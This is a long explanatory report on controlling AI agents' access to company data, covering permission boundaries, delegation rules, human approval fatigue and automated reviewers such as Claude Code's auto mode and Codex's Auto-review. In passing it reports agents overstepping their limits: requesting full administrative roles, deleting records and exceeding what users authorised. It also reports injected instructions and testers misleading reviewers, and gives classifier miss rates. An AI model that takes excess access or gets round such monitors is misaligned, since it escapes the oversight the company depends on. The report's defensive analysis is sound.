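The rule has two weaknesses if a company wants to use it for access to shared data. The agent runs under the user's identity, so the operating system would presumably allow the write, and the protection depends on the agent's software pausing for approval. The user who set the task also answers the request, so the approval isn't independent.

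A company can better protect the important settings by storing them under a different account and giving the agent read-only access. The agent's attempts to change them then fail even if its software never shows a prompt. The protected files should include the agent's list of tools and connectors, the rules about when it must ask, and the program that enforces those rules. The agent can keep its notes and preferences in a separate file, as long as nothing in it can override the protected settings.

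### A ceiling on what any grant can confer

A company may still miss a way for an agent to grant itself access, or an approver may approve far too much. A cap on the agent's permissions limits the damage in both cases. In AWS, an administrator can set this cap by attaching a "permissions boundary" to an account or role, alongside the ordinary policies that grant permissions. The account or role can then do only what both its policies and its boundary allow.

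Suppose the sales database is on AWS, and the finance agent's boundary allows it to read the orders and refunds tables:

| Grant | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Read orders | Read orders |
| Read and delete orders | Read orders |
| Read payroll | Nothing |
| Full administrator access | Read orders and refunds |

The last row is the most important. If the provisioning service mistakenly made the agent an administrator, the agent could still only read two tables.

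The boundary works only if the agent can't loosen or remove it, so it needs its own node in the graph, with an arrow from everyone who can edit or detach it. The provisioning service shouldn't be among them, because in the worked example the agent could gain control of that service and use it to remove the boundary or create a second account without one. AWS administrators can prevent this with a condition that lets a service create accounts, or change their permissions, only if a particular boundary is attached.

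AWS lets administrators attach a policy to a resource, such as a storage bucket, as well as to an account. In some cases, a resource's policy can give a named user access that the user's permissions boundary doesn't list, unless the boundary explicitly forbids it.

A boundary that allows every task the agent might have will be too broad for most of them. If the finance agent needs payroll data once a year, it would be safer for the company to use a separate account with its own boundary for that job than to raise the agent's boundary permanently, which would weaken it for the rest of the year.

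### Delegated authority that can only shrink

Agents also pass work to other agents, and permissions can grow at each handover. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes that an agent handing over part of its task should pass on only the strict subset of its access needed for that part. If the finance agent asks a second agent to draw a chart of orders, the second agent can read the orders table but not the refunds. Someone who tricks the charting agent then can't use it to read refunds.

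Another proposal is "meta-permissions", which limit what an agent may grant to others. An agent may be good at using a database of orders but poor at judging which other agents should have access to it. It could then be allowed to read the orders but not to give other agents access to them, or it could need an outside verifier's approval before doing so.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, turn the idea of delegation into rules that software can check. They prove that under their rules an agent can get access to a piece of data only if three conditions hold:

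1. Some human has that permission for the data.
2. An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that human to the agent.
3. The agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the data.

If the analyst at the start of a chain loses her access to refunds, every agent that depended on her for that access loses it too, unless another authorised person has also delegated it to that agent. The checks seem fast enough to run on every call. In tests on invented company data with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than seven milliseconds, although the new rules made the average check take up to 2.2 times as long.

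The proof doesn't guarantee that permissions shrink at every step, because someone first has to define what counts as a smaller permission. Viewing a budget is clearly a smaller permission than editing it, but it is harder to rank commenting on it against exporting it. Ibrahim and Li leave that ordering to each company. They also allow "full delegation", which passes on everything the human can do and is risky if the human is an administrator.

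The protection also requires every access to pass through a component that checks the rules. The proof doesn't cover a database that accepts a direct connection with an old password, or tampering with the record of delegations. If an agent can write to that record, it can invent a delegation from the sales manager, and the software, working as designed, will accept the chain as valid. The company has to protect the record in the same way as the provisioning service's code.

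### What the graph leaves out

A graph shows only the connections someone has put into it. PocketOS would probably have drawn an arrow from its coding agent to its web domains and none to its storage, because nobody there knew that the token could delete volumes. Permissions that an account inherits from a group or a parent folder are also easy to miss. An organisation can reduce these gaps by building the graph from its systems' actual settings instead of its documentation, and by searching for credentials in every file the agent can read. Trying to make the forbidden change on the live system may reveal a connection that both methods missed.

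Shared credentials cause a different error. Suppose the graph shows the finance agent and an engineer as separate nodes, but the agent sometimes runs under the engineer's login. The search finds no route because the company has removed the agent's own permission to edit the settings file. But the engineer can still edit the file, so the agent can too whenever it uses his login. The company should merge the two nodes and search again from the combined one. Ending the shared login would be better still, since the combined node will usually have far more access than the agent needs.

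Data can also reach an agent without any change in permissions. Bishop adds separate rules to the take-grant model to cover this. Under one of them, a party that can read one file and write to another can pass information between the two. If the analyst copies the refunds table into a folder that the finance agent can read, the agent can read the refunds even though its access to the database has not changed. A company that cares mainly about the data should add arrows for reading and writing and run a second search.

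Deleting the approver from the graph means assuming that he makes no mistakes, but he may not realise what he is approving. Under Snyder's definition of theft, the owner of a right never gives that right away, but someone may trick him into giving away another right that leads to it. For example, a manager could reject every request for the sales database and then approve one for the settings file, because that request mentions only a reporting script.

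## How carefully do people review requests that an agent has drafted?

When the finance agent can get access to the sales database only through the sales manager, the company depends on how carefully he reviews the agent's requests. If he approves every request, the separate provisioning service and the protected settings files only ensure that the agent gets exactly the access it requested.

Researchers have studied how people respond to coding agents' prompts and how managers review access that employees already have. Nobody in these studies reviewed an access request that an AI had drafted, so the evidence on the finance team's case is indirect.

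### What the approver has to judge

The sales manager has to decide whether the finance team really needs the data, whether the request is for the narrowest access that would do, who else would gain access, and when it should end. Suppose the agent sends him this:

> The finance agent requires access to the sales database to support accurate and timely quarter-end reconciliation. Please approve.

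It sounds reasonable, but he can't answer any of his questions from it. A reviewable version of the same request might look like this:

| Field | Request |
|---|---|
| Account | The finance agent's own account |
| Data | Orders and refunds tables, read only |
| Need | Match 1,140 invoices to orders by 15 January |
| Narrower option | Monthly totals, which don't show individual refunds |
| Who else could see the data | 14 members of the finance channel, including two contractors |
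| Access ends | 22 January |
| Submitted by | The analyst |

He can now ask whether the contractors should see refunds, or whether the agent could do without customers' names. Lumos' *Reviewing an Access Policy as a Policy Reviewer*, written for customers of its access software, has a checklist with similar questions about whether everyone a policy covers needs the permission and whether the access level is higher than the job requires. *To authorize or not authorize* (2014), based partly on interviews about reviewing access in organisations, adds that reviewers need to know people's jobs, their existing access and the history of the policy.

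Agents sometimes choose far more access than a task needs. Anthropic's post about its coding agent, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes a case inside the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check stopped it. If a person had instead reviewed a request that gave only the role's name, they would have had to know what the role included to notice the problem.

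### What a 97 percent approval rate means

According to Anthropic, users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93 percent. Each prompt is for a single tool call, such as running a command, and most of these commands are probably harmless.

Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests by reflex. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying close attention to prompts after approving many of them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, and that reason seldom applies to a routine request such as listing the files in a folder.

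The approval rate can't show how carefully people review requests, because careful and careless approvers can have the same rate. Suppose two managers each receive 1,000 access requests, of which 30 are unsound, and each rejects 30. One manager reads the requests properly, while the other rejects them more or less at random.

| | Careful manager | Careless manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sound requests approved, out of 970 | 967 | 941 |
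| Unsound requests approved, out of 30 | 3 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Schira (2018), in *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, says that if reviewers remove very little access during periodic access reviews, the company's controls may be extremely good, or the reviewers may be tired.

To tell careful review from careless approval, someone has to know which requests were unsound. In a coding study of Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

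This is strong evidence that people can approve something dangerous even when it is shown to them. The exact rate may not carry over to real work, because the testers were in a test environment and had none of their own code to lose. The fall from 17 to 5 percent may also exaggerate fatigue, since testers who click without reading get through prompts faster and may be more likely to reach the fiftieth. The figures also come from Anthropic, which published them to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check.

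An access request differs from these prompts in ways that could help the approver. The sales manager might get five requests a week, at moments when he can stop and think, whereas a developer gets dozens in the middle of another job. The manager is also responsible for the database. But he usually knows less about the task than the developer does, and one wrong approval may allow hundreds of queries.

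### What people overlook

Inattention to permission requests predates AI agents. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that Android users paid limited attention to apps' requests and had a limited understanding of them.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' requests, then ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed, and a fifth approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and social media, and people tend to overrate their own care, so practitioners in general may be less careful than the respondents reported.

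The respondents paid attention to risk. About 77 percent looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98 percent were more willing to grant read-only access. That makes sense for protecting code, but it works less well for the sales database, where the main danger is that the wrong people will read customers' refunds. The sales manager could see "read only" on the finance agent's request and feel reassured about a risk he doesn't have. Yet 62 percent of respondents said they would never give an agent sensitive data, so he might respond differently if the request described the table as "customers' payment records".

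In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The screen described every action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money.

One group of 34 had to approve or deny all 18 actions. They approved the seven that went too far 40 percent of the time, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Not all of these approvals were serious mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Twelve let it read recent bank transactions to help with the trip budget, which is closer to an access request because the agent had a plausible use for private data that its task didn't require.

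More effort doesn't always help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Similarly, the sales manager might spend ten minutes confirming that the table names, account and end date are correct, and never ask whether the monthly totals would be enough.

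*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested people on websites with manipulative designs, such as those that steer visitors into unwanted choices, is more encouraging about human oversight. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. They often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they also focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Similarly, an approver can judge an agent's plan quite well but miss a better one that the agent never mentioned.

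### How managers review existing access

Many companies regularly ask managers to confirm or remove their staff's permissions. These reviews are about access itself, so they resemble the sales manager's job more than a coding agent's prompts do. But they cover permissions people already hold, and no AI wrote a case for those permissions.

Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, cite a real case from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) in which reviewers removed only 1.2 percent of the permissions they looked at. Baumer and colleagues also asked ten specialists how much access in medium and large organisations is excessive, and their average estimate was 22.8 percent. If that held for the company in the case, its reviewers would have left most of the excessive permissions in place. But nobody measured the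 excess at that company, so its reviewers may have missed much less.

Groll (2025) gives three reasons why an unsure reviewer tends to confirm access:

- Somebody probably approved it before, so there was presumably a good reason for it.
- Removing access by mistake stops someone's work at once, while keeping it by mistake usually has no immediate effect.
- Colleagues therefore notice a wrong removal much more than a wrong confirmation.

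A new request has no earlier approval to reassure the sales manager, but the analyst's name on it may have the same effect. The other two reasons apply with little change. The finance team will complain that afternoon if he refuses, but he may never hear about it if he approves too much.

Baumer and colleagues removed most of these pressures in an experiment in which 102 students reviewed 160 permissions in an imaginary marketing department. The students had a one-page description of each team's work, which was enough to decide every case, and nobody would complain about a removal. Half of the permissions were excessive, but the students kept 56 percent of them all, and 21.6 percent of those they kept were excessive.

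So even reviewers with the right information and no angry colleagues make a fair number of mistakes. The average review took 22 minutes, again about eight seconds per decision. Slower students were not generally more accurate, but the six who finished in six minutes or less did much worse than the rest. Unlike the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, the students judged their own performance fairly well. The page of facts may explain the difference, since students who guessed could tell that they hadn't checked it, whereas people who miss a hidden defect have no sign that they missed anything.

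### What changes when an agent writes the request

An employee in a hurry may well write a request as vague as the one above. An agent can fill in every field each time, look up the exact table names and list the narrower options it considered. If all requests have the same layout, the sales manager knows where to find the end date and can compare each request with the previous one.

The same regularity makes requests easier to skim. Familiarity was the main reason Salerno and colleagues' participants became less careful. If the agent misunderstands what a table contains, it may also repeat the mistake in every request that mentions the table, and the approver could mistake the repeated wording for established fact.

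A well-written reason is also weaker evidence when an agent drafted it. When an analyst had to write three clear paragraphs herself, the approver could infer that she had thought about the need and cared enough to explain it. An agent can write just as clearly for any request, including a needless one. In the table above, the statement that monthly totals don't show individual refunds may be true, but an agent that never opened the folder could also have written it.

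Approvers may also defer to the agent because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available information points against it. Baumer and colleagues have some data on suggestions in access decisions. Their software preselected "accept" for every permission for one group of students and "reject" for another, so each group's preselected answers were right for half the permissions.

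They later regrouped the decisions by whether the preselected answer was right. Where it was right, 17.8 percent of the permissions that students kept were excessive, compared with 23.8 percent where it was wrong. The preselected answer influenced the students, but they often overruled it. An agent's written recommendation might have more influence than a preselected button because it comes with reasons, or less if the approver has seen the agent make mistakes.

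More requests will probably arrive too. If the sales manager has an hour a week for them, he can spend five minutes on each of twelve requests but only one minute on each of sixty. One minute gives him time to read the form but not to open the monthly totals and check whether they would be enough.

### Showing the approver the change in access

A simple improvement is to show reviewers exactly what will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the user's review of the agent's actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information, typically because it showed a command without its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any instructions the file contains. Similarly, the access request "Add finance-agent to SLS-RPT-02" doesn't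 show what the agent would gain. The screen should list the tables that group can read and mark the ones the agent can't read now.

There is modest experimental evidence that better screens help reviewers. *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap*, from LERSSE, a security laboratory at the University of British Columbia, describes an interface designed around the context reviewers need. In most of the scenarios tested, reviewers worked more efficiently with it than with two existing designs. But saving reviewers time doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Even with clear descriptions, the people in Yan's study who decided on all 18 actions approved 40 percent of the excessive ones. A clear screen can help approvers decide well, but they still have to ask whether the task needs the access.

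As with Emily's dashboard, the workflow should take those facts from the company's systems rather than the agent's text, although none of these experiments compared the two sources. The application can list the role's actual permissions, and Slack can supply the number of people in the channel.

The agent's reason can't come from system records, so it should appear separately, under a label such as "Agent's explanation, not verified". Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what its user intended. For access requests, the screen could show the analyst's instruction in her own words next to the access requested. If she wrote "check whether our Q4 invoices add up" and the request covers five years of customer orders, the sales manager could question the difference without knowing much about databases.

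### Defaults, fewer requests and better-placed approvers

The evidence for narrow defaults as a remedy is mixed. Students who started with "reject" already selected kept 52 percent of the permissions, compared with 58 percent for those who started with nothing selected. They removed more access, including some that people needed, and their decisions were not significantly better. Preselecting either answer made the work faster and less frustrating.

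A company could put the default in the content of the request instead of on the approver's button. The form could start with read-only access to no tables and an end date two weeks away, so that the agent or analyst has to add anything else the task needs. Baumer and colleagues didn't test this. A careless approval would grant less, and if two weeks is too short, the team would soon notice and ask for more time.

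Making approvers write down their reasons is less promising. One specialist whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed had tried it in access reviews, but a reviewer typed question marks into every box to get past the check.

The fall in Anthropic's figures over a long session suggests that people would review better if they had fewer prompts, but current products don't make this easy. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. These agents tended either to ask the user very often or to leave decisions to an automated reviewer that the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission setting, and users couldn't approve any in advance. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, users couldn't set permissions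 at all.

Approval settings didn't always work as labelled. When Michael and Roesner tried the products in May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected, and the browser's log marked the call as needing no approval. Vendors may have changed the products since, but a company that relies on such a setting should still check that the prompt appears.

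Twelve of the 21 proposals spare users' attention by reducing the work of writing rules, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them from the task. But none combines this with both formally defined rules and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which would make a quick approval less risky.

Yan's results suggest that counting prompts alone can be misleading. A second group set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but still approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about. The system also blocked fewer excessive actions overall than when people decided on everything. Participants had chosen "ask" for 81 percent of their rules,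 so they left most decisions until later. The groups may not be fully comparable, because Yan added people to this one after random assignment had ended, and its members saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask".

For another group, an automated reviewer forwarded ten of the 18 actions for human approval, including all seven excessive ones. People in this group approved 46 percent of the excessive actions, so seeing fewer prompts didn't make them stricter than the people who saw all 18.

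These results and Anthropic's can both be right. Fifty routine prompts may wear people down, while cutting them from 18 to 11 in a ten-minute exercise makes little difference. People who have set up their own rules may also relax because they feel protected, though Yan didn't test that explanation. The best requests for the sales manager to remove are unnecessary ones, such as a request for data the team already has. Combining several requests into one broad request would also shorten his queue, but he would then have to approve or refuse them all together.

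Finally, the company has to choose the right approver. *Certification campaign reviews* explains that Okta's access-review product can group permissions by resource, for the people who own the data, or by person, for managers checking their own staff. An owner such as the sales manager knows which tables are sensitive and who normally sees them. The finance team's manager knows whether the check is worth doing, but he also wants it finished and may not know what else is in the refunds table.

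None of these studies measured whether owners make better decisions than managers. The case for owners is that they would be held responsible for a leak and can understand a precise description of the data without help. Owners usually know less about the task, so the sales manager should be able to put the request on hold until the analyst answers his questions. If he can only approve or refuse a day before the quarter-end deadline, he will be tempted to approve a request he doesn't understand.

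## When can software approve a request instead of a person?

A sales manager who approves nearly every request could leave the job to software, which answers at once and doesn't get tired. Companies do this by writing fixed rules that approve low-risk requests, having an administrator set a policy once so that employees get access without asking, or having an AI model judge each request. People make the decision in advance when they set rules and policies, but an AI reviewer makes a new judgment each time, so its error rate matters much more.

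### Fixed rules for low-risk requests

A rule at the finance team's company might approve a request if the access is read-only, the table's owner has labelled it "internal" rather than "confidential", and the access ends within fourteen days. Software checks each condition against the company's records and sends the request to the sales manager if any condition isn't met. The same request always gets the same answer, and anyone can read the rule to find out why.

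The sales manager now uses his judgment when he labels the tables. If he labels the refunds table "internal" by mistake, the rule will approve every short request to read it until somebody notices. The rule also applies to each request separately. An agent could get order numbers one week and customer addresses the next, and the two together might be much more sensitive than either alone.

People also tend to write rules that are too broad. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered "python" or a similar program that can run any code, so in practice they allowed everything. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, including one settings file that always allowed a command that starts another copy of the agent with its checks off. The equivalent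 for access requests would be a rule that approves every request from the finance team.

### A policy that an administrator sets once

Enterprise-managed authorisation lets a company connect Claude to a service for many employees at once. Anthropic describes the set-up in these steps:

1. The administrator picks a connector, such as Slack or Notion, and confirms that Claude is linked to the company's identity provider, the service that handles employees' sign-ins. Anthropic supports only Okta so far.
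2. She configures the connector in Okta and in the connected service's own settings, then runs a test.
3. She chooses which roles will get the connector. For a pilot, she can pick one team's custom role and leave out the built-in ones.
4. She chooses the scopes, meaning the permissions Claude can request, and can narrow them for particular roles.
5. She saves the policy and turns it on.

An employee in one of those roles then has the connector, for her own use of Claude, the first time she logs in.

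The employee no longer requests the connector or signs in to the service to authorise Claude. No Owner checks whether she needs it, and nobody considers the particular task she would use it for. Whoever assigns employees to roles now in effect grants access, perhaps without realising it. A manager who moves someone into the sales role to fix her calendar may also give her the sales team's connectors.

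Removing an employee from the identity provider also removes their connector access, although an open session lasts until its token expires or someone revokes it. Employees can still add personal connectors. If the administrator leaves individual sign-in on, Claude also falls back to it when sign-in through the identity provider fails. The administrator can require a connector to use only the identity provider, and should do so if the company wants the policy to cover everyone.

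This arrangement works well for a tool that everyone in a role uses daily, but poorly for the refunds table, because a person's role doesn't show whether this quarter's check needs customers' names.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model replaces most of the user's permission prompts. Anthropic introduced this mode as an option in March 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

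In Claude Code, many actions skip model review because fixed rules let Claude read files and edit those inside the project folder. A classifier, run as a separate model call, checks the rest, including shell commands and calls to outside services. Its first pass gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If that pass flags an action, a second pass reasons through the same material and decides whether to block it. Claude receives the reason for any block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

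The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude's arguments couldn't influence the classifier's decisions, and found that the classifier did worse with the extra material. The drawback is that if Claude deletes a job the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number Claude looked up from one it made up.

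A reviewer can err by approving an action it should have stopped or by refusing a harmless one. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier refused 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff, and approved 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The 17 percent is about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treats this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An access reviewer could easily make the same mistake when an analyst tells her agent to "get whatever you need for the quarter-end check".

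In the August study, human testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with invented cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7 percent of attacks, down from 12 percent.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse figure, a false approval rate of 81 percent, in a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations in running software systems. This was partly because many risky changes were edits to project files and never reached the classifier. The test came before the August version, and ambiguous cases are harder than ordinary ones, but access requests are often ambiguous too. If a company keeps its access rules as code, a change to those rules could be an edit to a project file. Anthropic leaves such edits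 to later review through version control, so the company using the agent still needs someone to approve the change before it takes effect.

### How Codex's Auto-review decides

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It has to ask for approval to do anything outside those limits. Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

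This reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier, including tool results and the messages that Codex showed the user. It can also look things up. This access could help it check whether a table's contents match the request's description, but it also exposes the reviewer to any misleading text the first agent has read.

If the reviewer refuses, Codex must find a safer approach or ask the user, and it may not try to reach the same result by a workaround. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

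*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox, and the automatic reviewer considered the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9 percent look like false refusals, but some may have been correct, since users approve things they shouldn't. The reviewer also wrongly approved 9.7 percent of invented cases in which an agent did too much.

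Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested Auto-review in July by hiding instructions in material that agents read. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time with no reviewer and 5.8 percent with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version, so its April figures and this test may not describe the current one.

In June, Codex users had to turn on Auto-review themselves. Michael and Roesner found that once it was on, it covered every tool in the session. A user couldn't, for instance, have it handle web searches while she approved database calls herself.

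### Microsoft's withdrawn Access Review Agent

Microsoft's Access Review Agent covered only permissions that employees already had. It recommended whether to keep or remove each one, and a reviewer made the decision in a chat, under their own identity.

Fixed scoring chose the recommendation, using signals such as whether the employee had signed in, had left the company, or had little in common with others who held the same access. A language model then turned those signals into a short explanation and answered questions. This division prevents the model from inventing a recommendation, but its fluent explanation could still make a weak score persuasive. The scoring also counted decisions from earlier reviews, so a careless approval one year could become a reason to approve again the next.

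Microsoft published no error rate. After customer feedback, it decided not to release the agent fully and scheduled the preview to end on 27 March 2026. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) records that Microsoft removed the agent from its list of Entra agents on 1 April. Microsoft says it will apply what it learned to its ordinary access reviews.

| Reviewer and test | False approvals | False refusals |
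|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March, real actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Auto mode, March, invented data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Auto mode, August, dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Auto mode, ambiguous situations | 81% | Not reported |
| Codex Auto-review, April | 9.7% of invented cases | Up to 0.9% |
| Access Review Agent | Not published | Not published |

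Auto mode's false approval rate ranges from under 6 to 81 percent, depending mainly on how hard the cases are. A company can't assume that any of these rates applies to its own access requests. To find its own rate, it would have to collect past requests, have the data's owners decide which were improper, and test the reviewer on those.

### What an error rate means for 1,000 requests

Suppose a company receives 1,000 access requests in a year, and 20 of them are improper. Its AI reviewer has the error rates from Anthropic's March test, so it approves 17 percent of improper requests and refuses 0.4 percent of proper ones. On average, the results would be:

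| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Proper requests (980) | 976 | 4 |
| Improper requests (20) | 3.4 | 16.6 |

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a reviewer. The reviewer is right 99.3 percent of the time, but software that approved every request would be right 98 percent of the time.

The harm from each mistake matters more. The reviewer approves about 287 proper requests for every improper one. If stopping a proper request loses the company an hour of work, letting the software approve requests is worthwhile as long as an improper grant loses it less than about 287 hours. Wrongly granting access to a list of meeting rooms does far less harm than that, while granting access to customers' payment records could do far more. If the false approval rate were 81 percent, 16 improper requests would get through and the limit would fall to about 60 hours.

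The company can put this limit in ordinary code instead of asking the model to weigh the harm of each mistake. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which code outside the model decided whether to accept proposed software changes, using thresholds based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. When a wrong acceptance was treated as ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, every version of the system rejected every change. This was the right result because the reviewers couldn't tell sound changes from unsound ones well enough to justify accepting any.

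### Is predicting a person's choice the same as consent?

A model could also try to predict what a particular person would decide. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share data, such as a passport number, to complete a task. Five questions included data that the task didn't need. The possible answers were "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never".

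The researchers then gave a language model each person's earlier answers, some personal details, and predictions based on people who had answered similarly. They tested it on 7,563 answers from 181 participants, and it predicted 85.1 percent correctly. It predicted approval for 15.2 percent of what people had refused, and refusal for 14.8 percent of what they had allowed. Always predicting "yes" would have been right 69 percent of the time. Without a person's earlier answers, the model was right only 66.9 percent of the time.

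When the model answered only if it was confident, it was right 94.4 percent of the time but answered only 25.9 percent of the requests. It was least accurate on some of the most sensitive data. For payment details, it was right 59.1 percent of the time, and most of its errors were refusals of access that people would have allowed.

Consent is something a person does, so even a perfect prediction that Emily would share her calendar doesn't mean that she has agreed to share it. Software acts on her consent when it applies a choice she made, such as "always" for her calendar, but not when it infers a yes from what similar people chose.

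The study's data support this distinction. On average, participants chose "always" or "never" for less than half of the data that tasks needed. For the rest, they said they wanted the assistant to ask again. Wu and colleagues left those answers out of the prediction test, so the 85.1 percent applies only to choices that people were willing to automate.

An accurate prediction of people's decisions also reproduces their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they shared it about 78 percent of the time. A model that learned the sales manager's habits would also approve the kinds of requests he approves without reading.

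Unlike Emily, who decides about her own data, the sales manager decides on the company's behalf, so the company can authorise software to decide instead. The record should name the policy the software applied and the policy's owner. It should not name the sales manager as the approver just because a model predicted that he would agree.

### The case for and against automation

The strongest argument for automation is that it saves people's attention for difficult requests. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review. Automation also lets an agent get access to a harmless table at night without waiting until morning.

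Software is also more consistent than people. In Anthropic's August study, auto mode's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted, while people's block rate fell in longer sessions. Software doesn't have to face an angry colleague after refusing a request, either.

Some evidence also comes from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the study with testers, because another model graded the harm and people may use manual approval for riskier work.

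The main argument against letting software approve requests is that no person has made the decision. If the finance agent pays improper refunds after a human approval, the company can ask the sales manager what he considered and change what he is responsible for. An AI reviewer can supply a reason, but it can't be held responsible for the result. Naming a policy owner helps only if that person reads a sample of the approvals and can switch the reviewer off, because otherwise the owner takes the blame without deciding anything.

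The worked example also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Suppose ten of the 20 improper requests exist because the drafting agent relied on a data catalogue that describes a table as "monthly totals" when it contains customers' names. A reviewer built on a similar model and using the same catalogue may rely on that description too, and approve all ten. If it also approves 17 percent of the other ten, it will grant nearly twelve improper requests instead of three or four. Using a different model might help, but having the software inspect the table's actual columns would help more.

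A person or agent may also try to deceive a reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found cases where testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They warn that an agent hiding its aims could write a request that looks harmless.

### When to keep a person

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Tomašev and colleagues argue more generally that oversight should depend on the task, including how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how much sensitive information it involves. For access requests, a person should decide if any of these applies:

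- **Sensitive data.** The request covers customers' payments, health records, passwords or anything else that would harm people if it leaked.
- **Power to change or delete.** The agent could alter the company's records or destroy them, as the agents at AWS and PocketOS did.
- **Power to grant further access.** The permission would let the agent change roles, policies or settings that control access, so one false approval could lead to many grants.
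- **Difficulty of reversal.** Removing the permission later wouldn't undo its effects, for instance because the agent could send data outside the company.

A request to read the meeting-room calendar for a week meets none of these criteria. The finance team's request is read-only and lasts ninety days, but it covers customers' refunds, so it should go to the sales manager.

The AI reviewer can still screen requests that a person has to approve. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 requests meet at least one criterion, including 12 of the 20 improper ones. If the AI reviewer checks these 100 first, it will refuse about ten of the 12. The sales manager then has about 90 requests to read, which takes him seven and a half hours a year at five minutes each, instead of 83 hours for all 1,000. He still has to find the two remaining improper ones, and he may read less carefully if he knows the software has already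 passed the requests.

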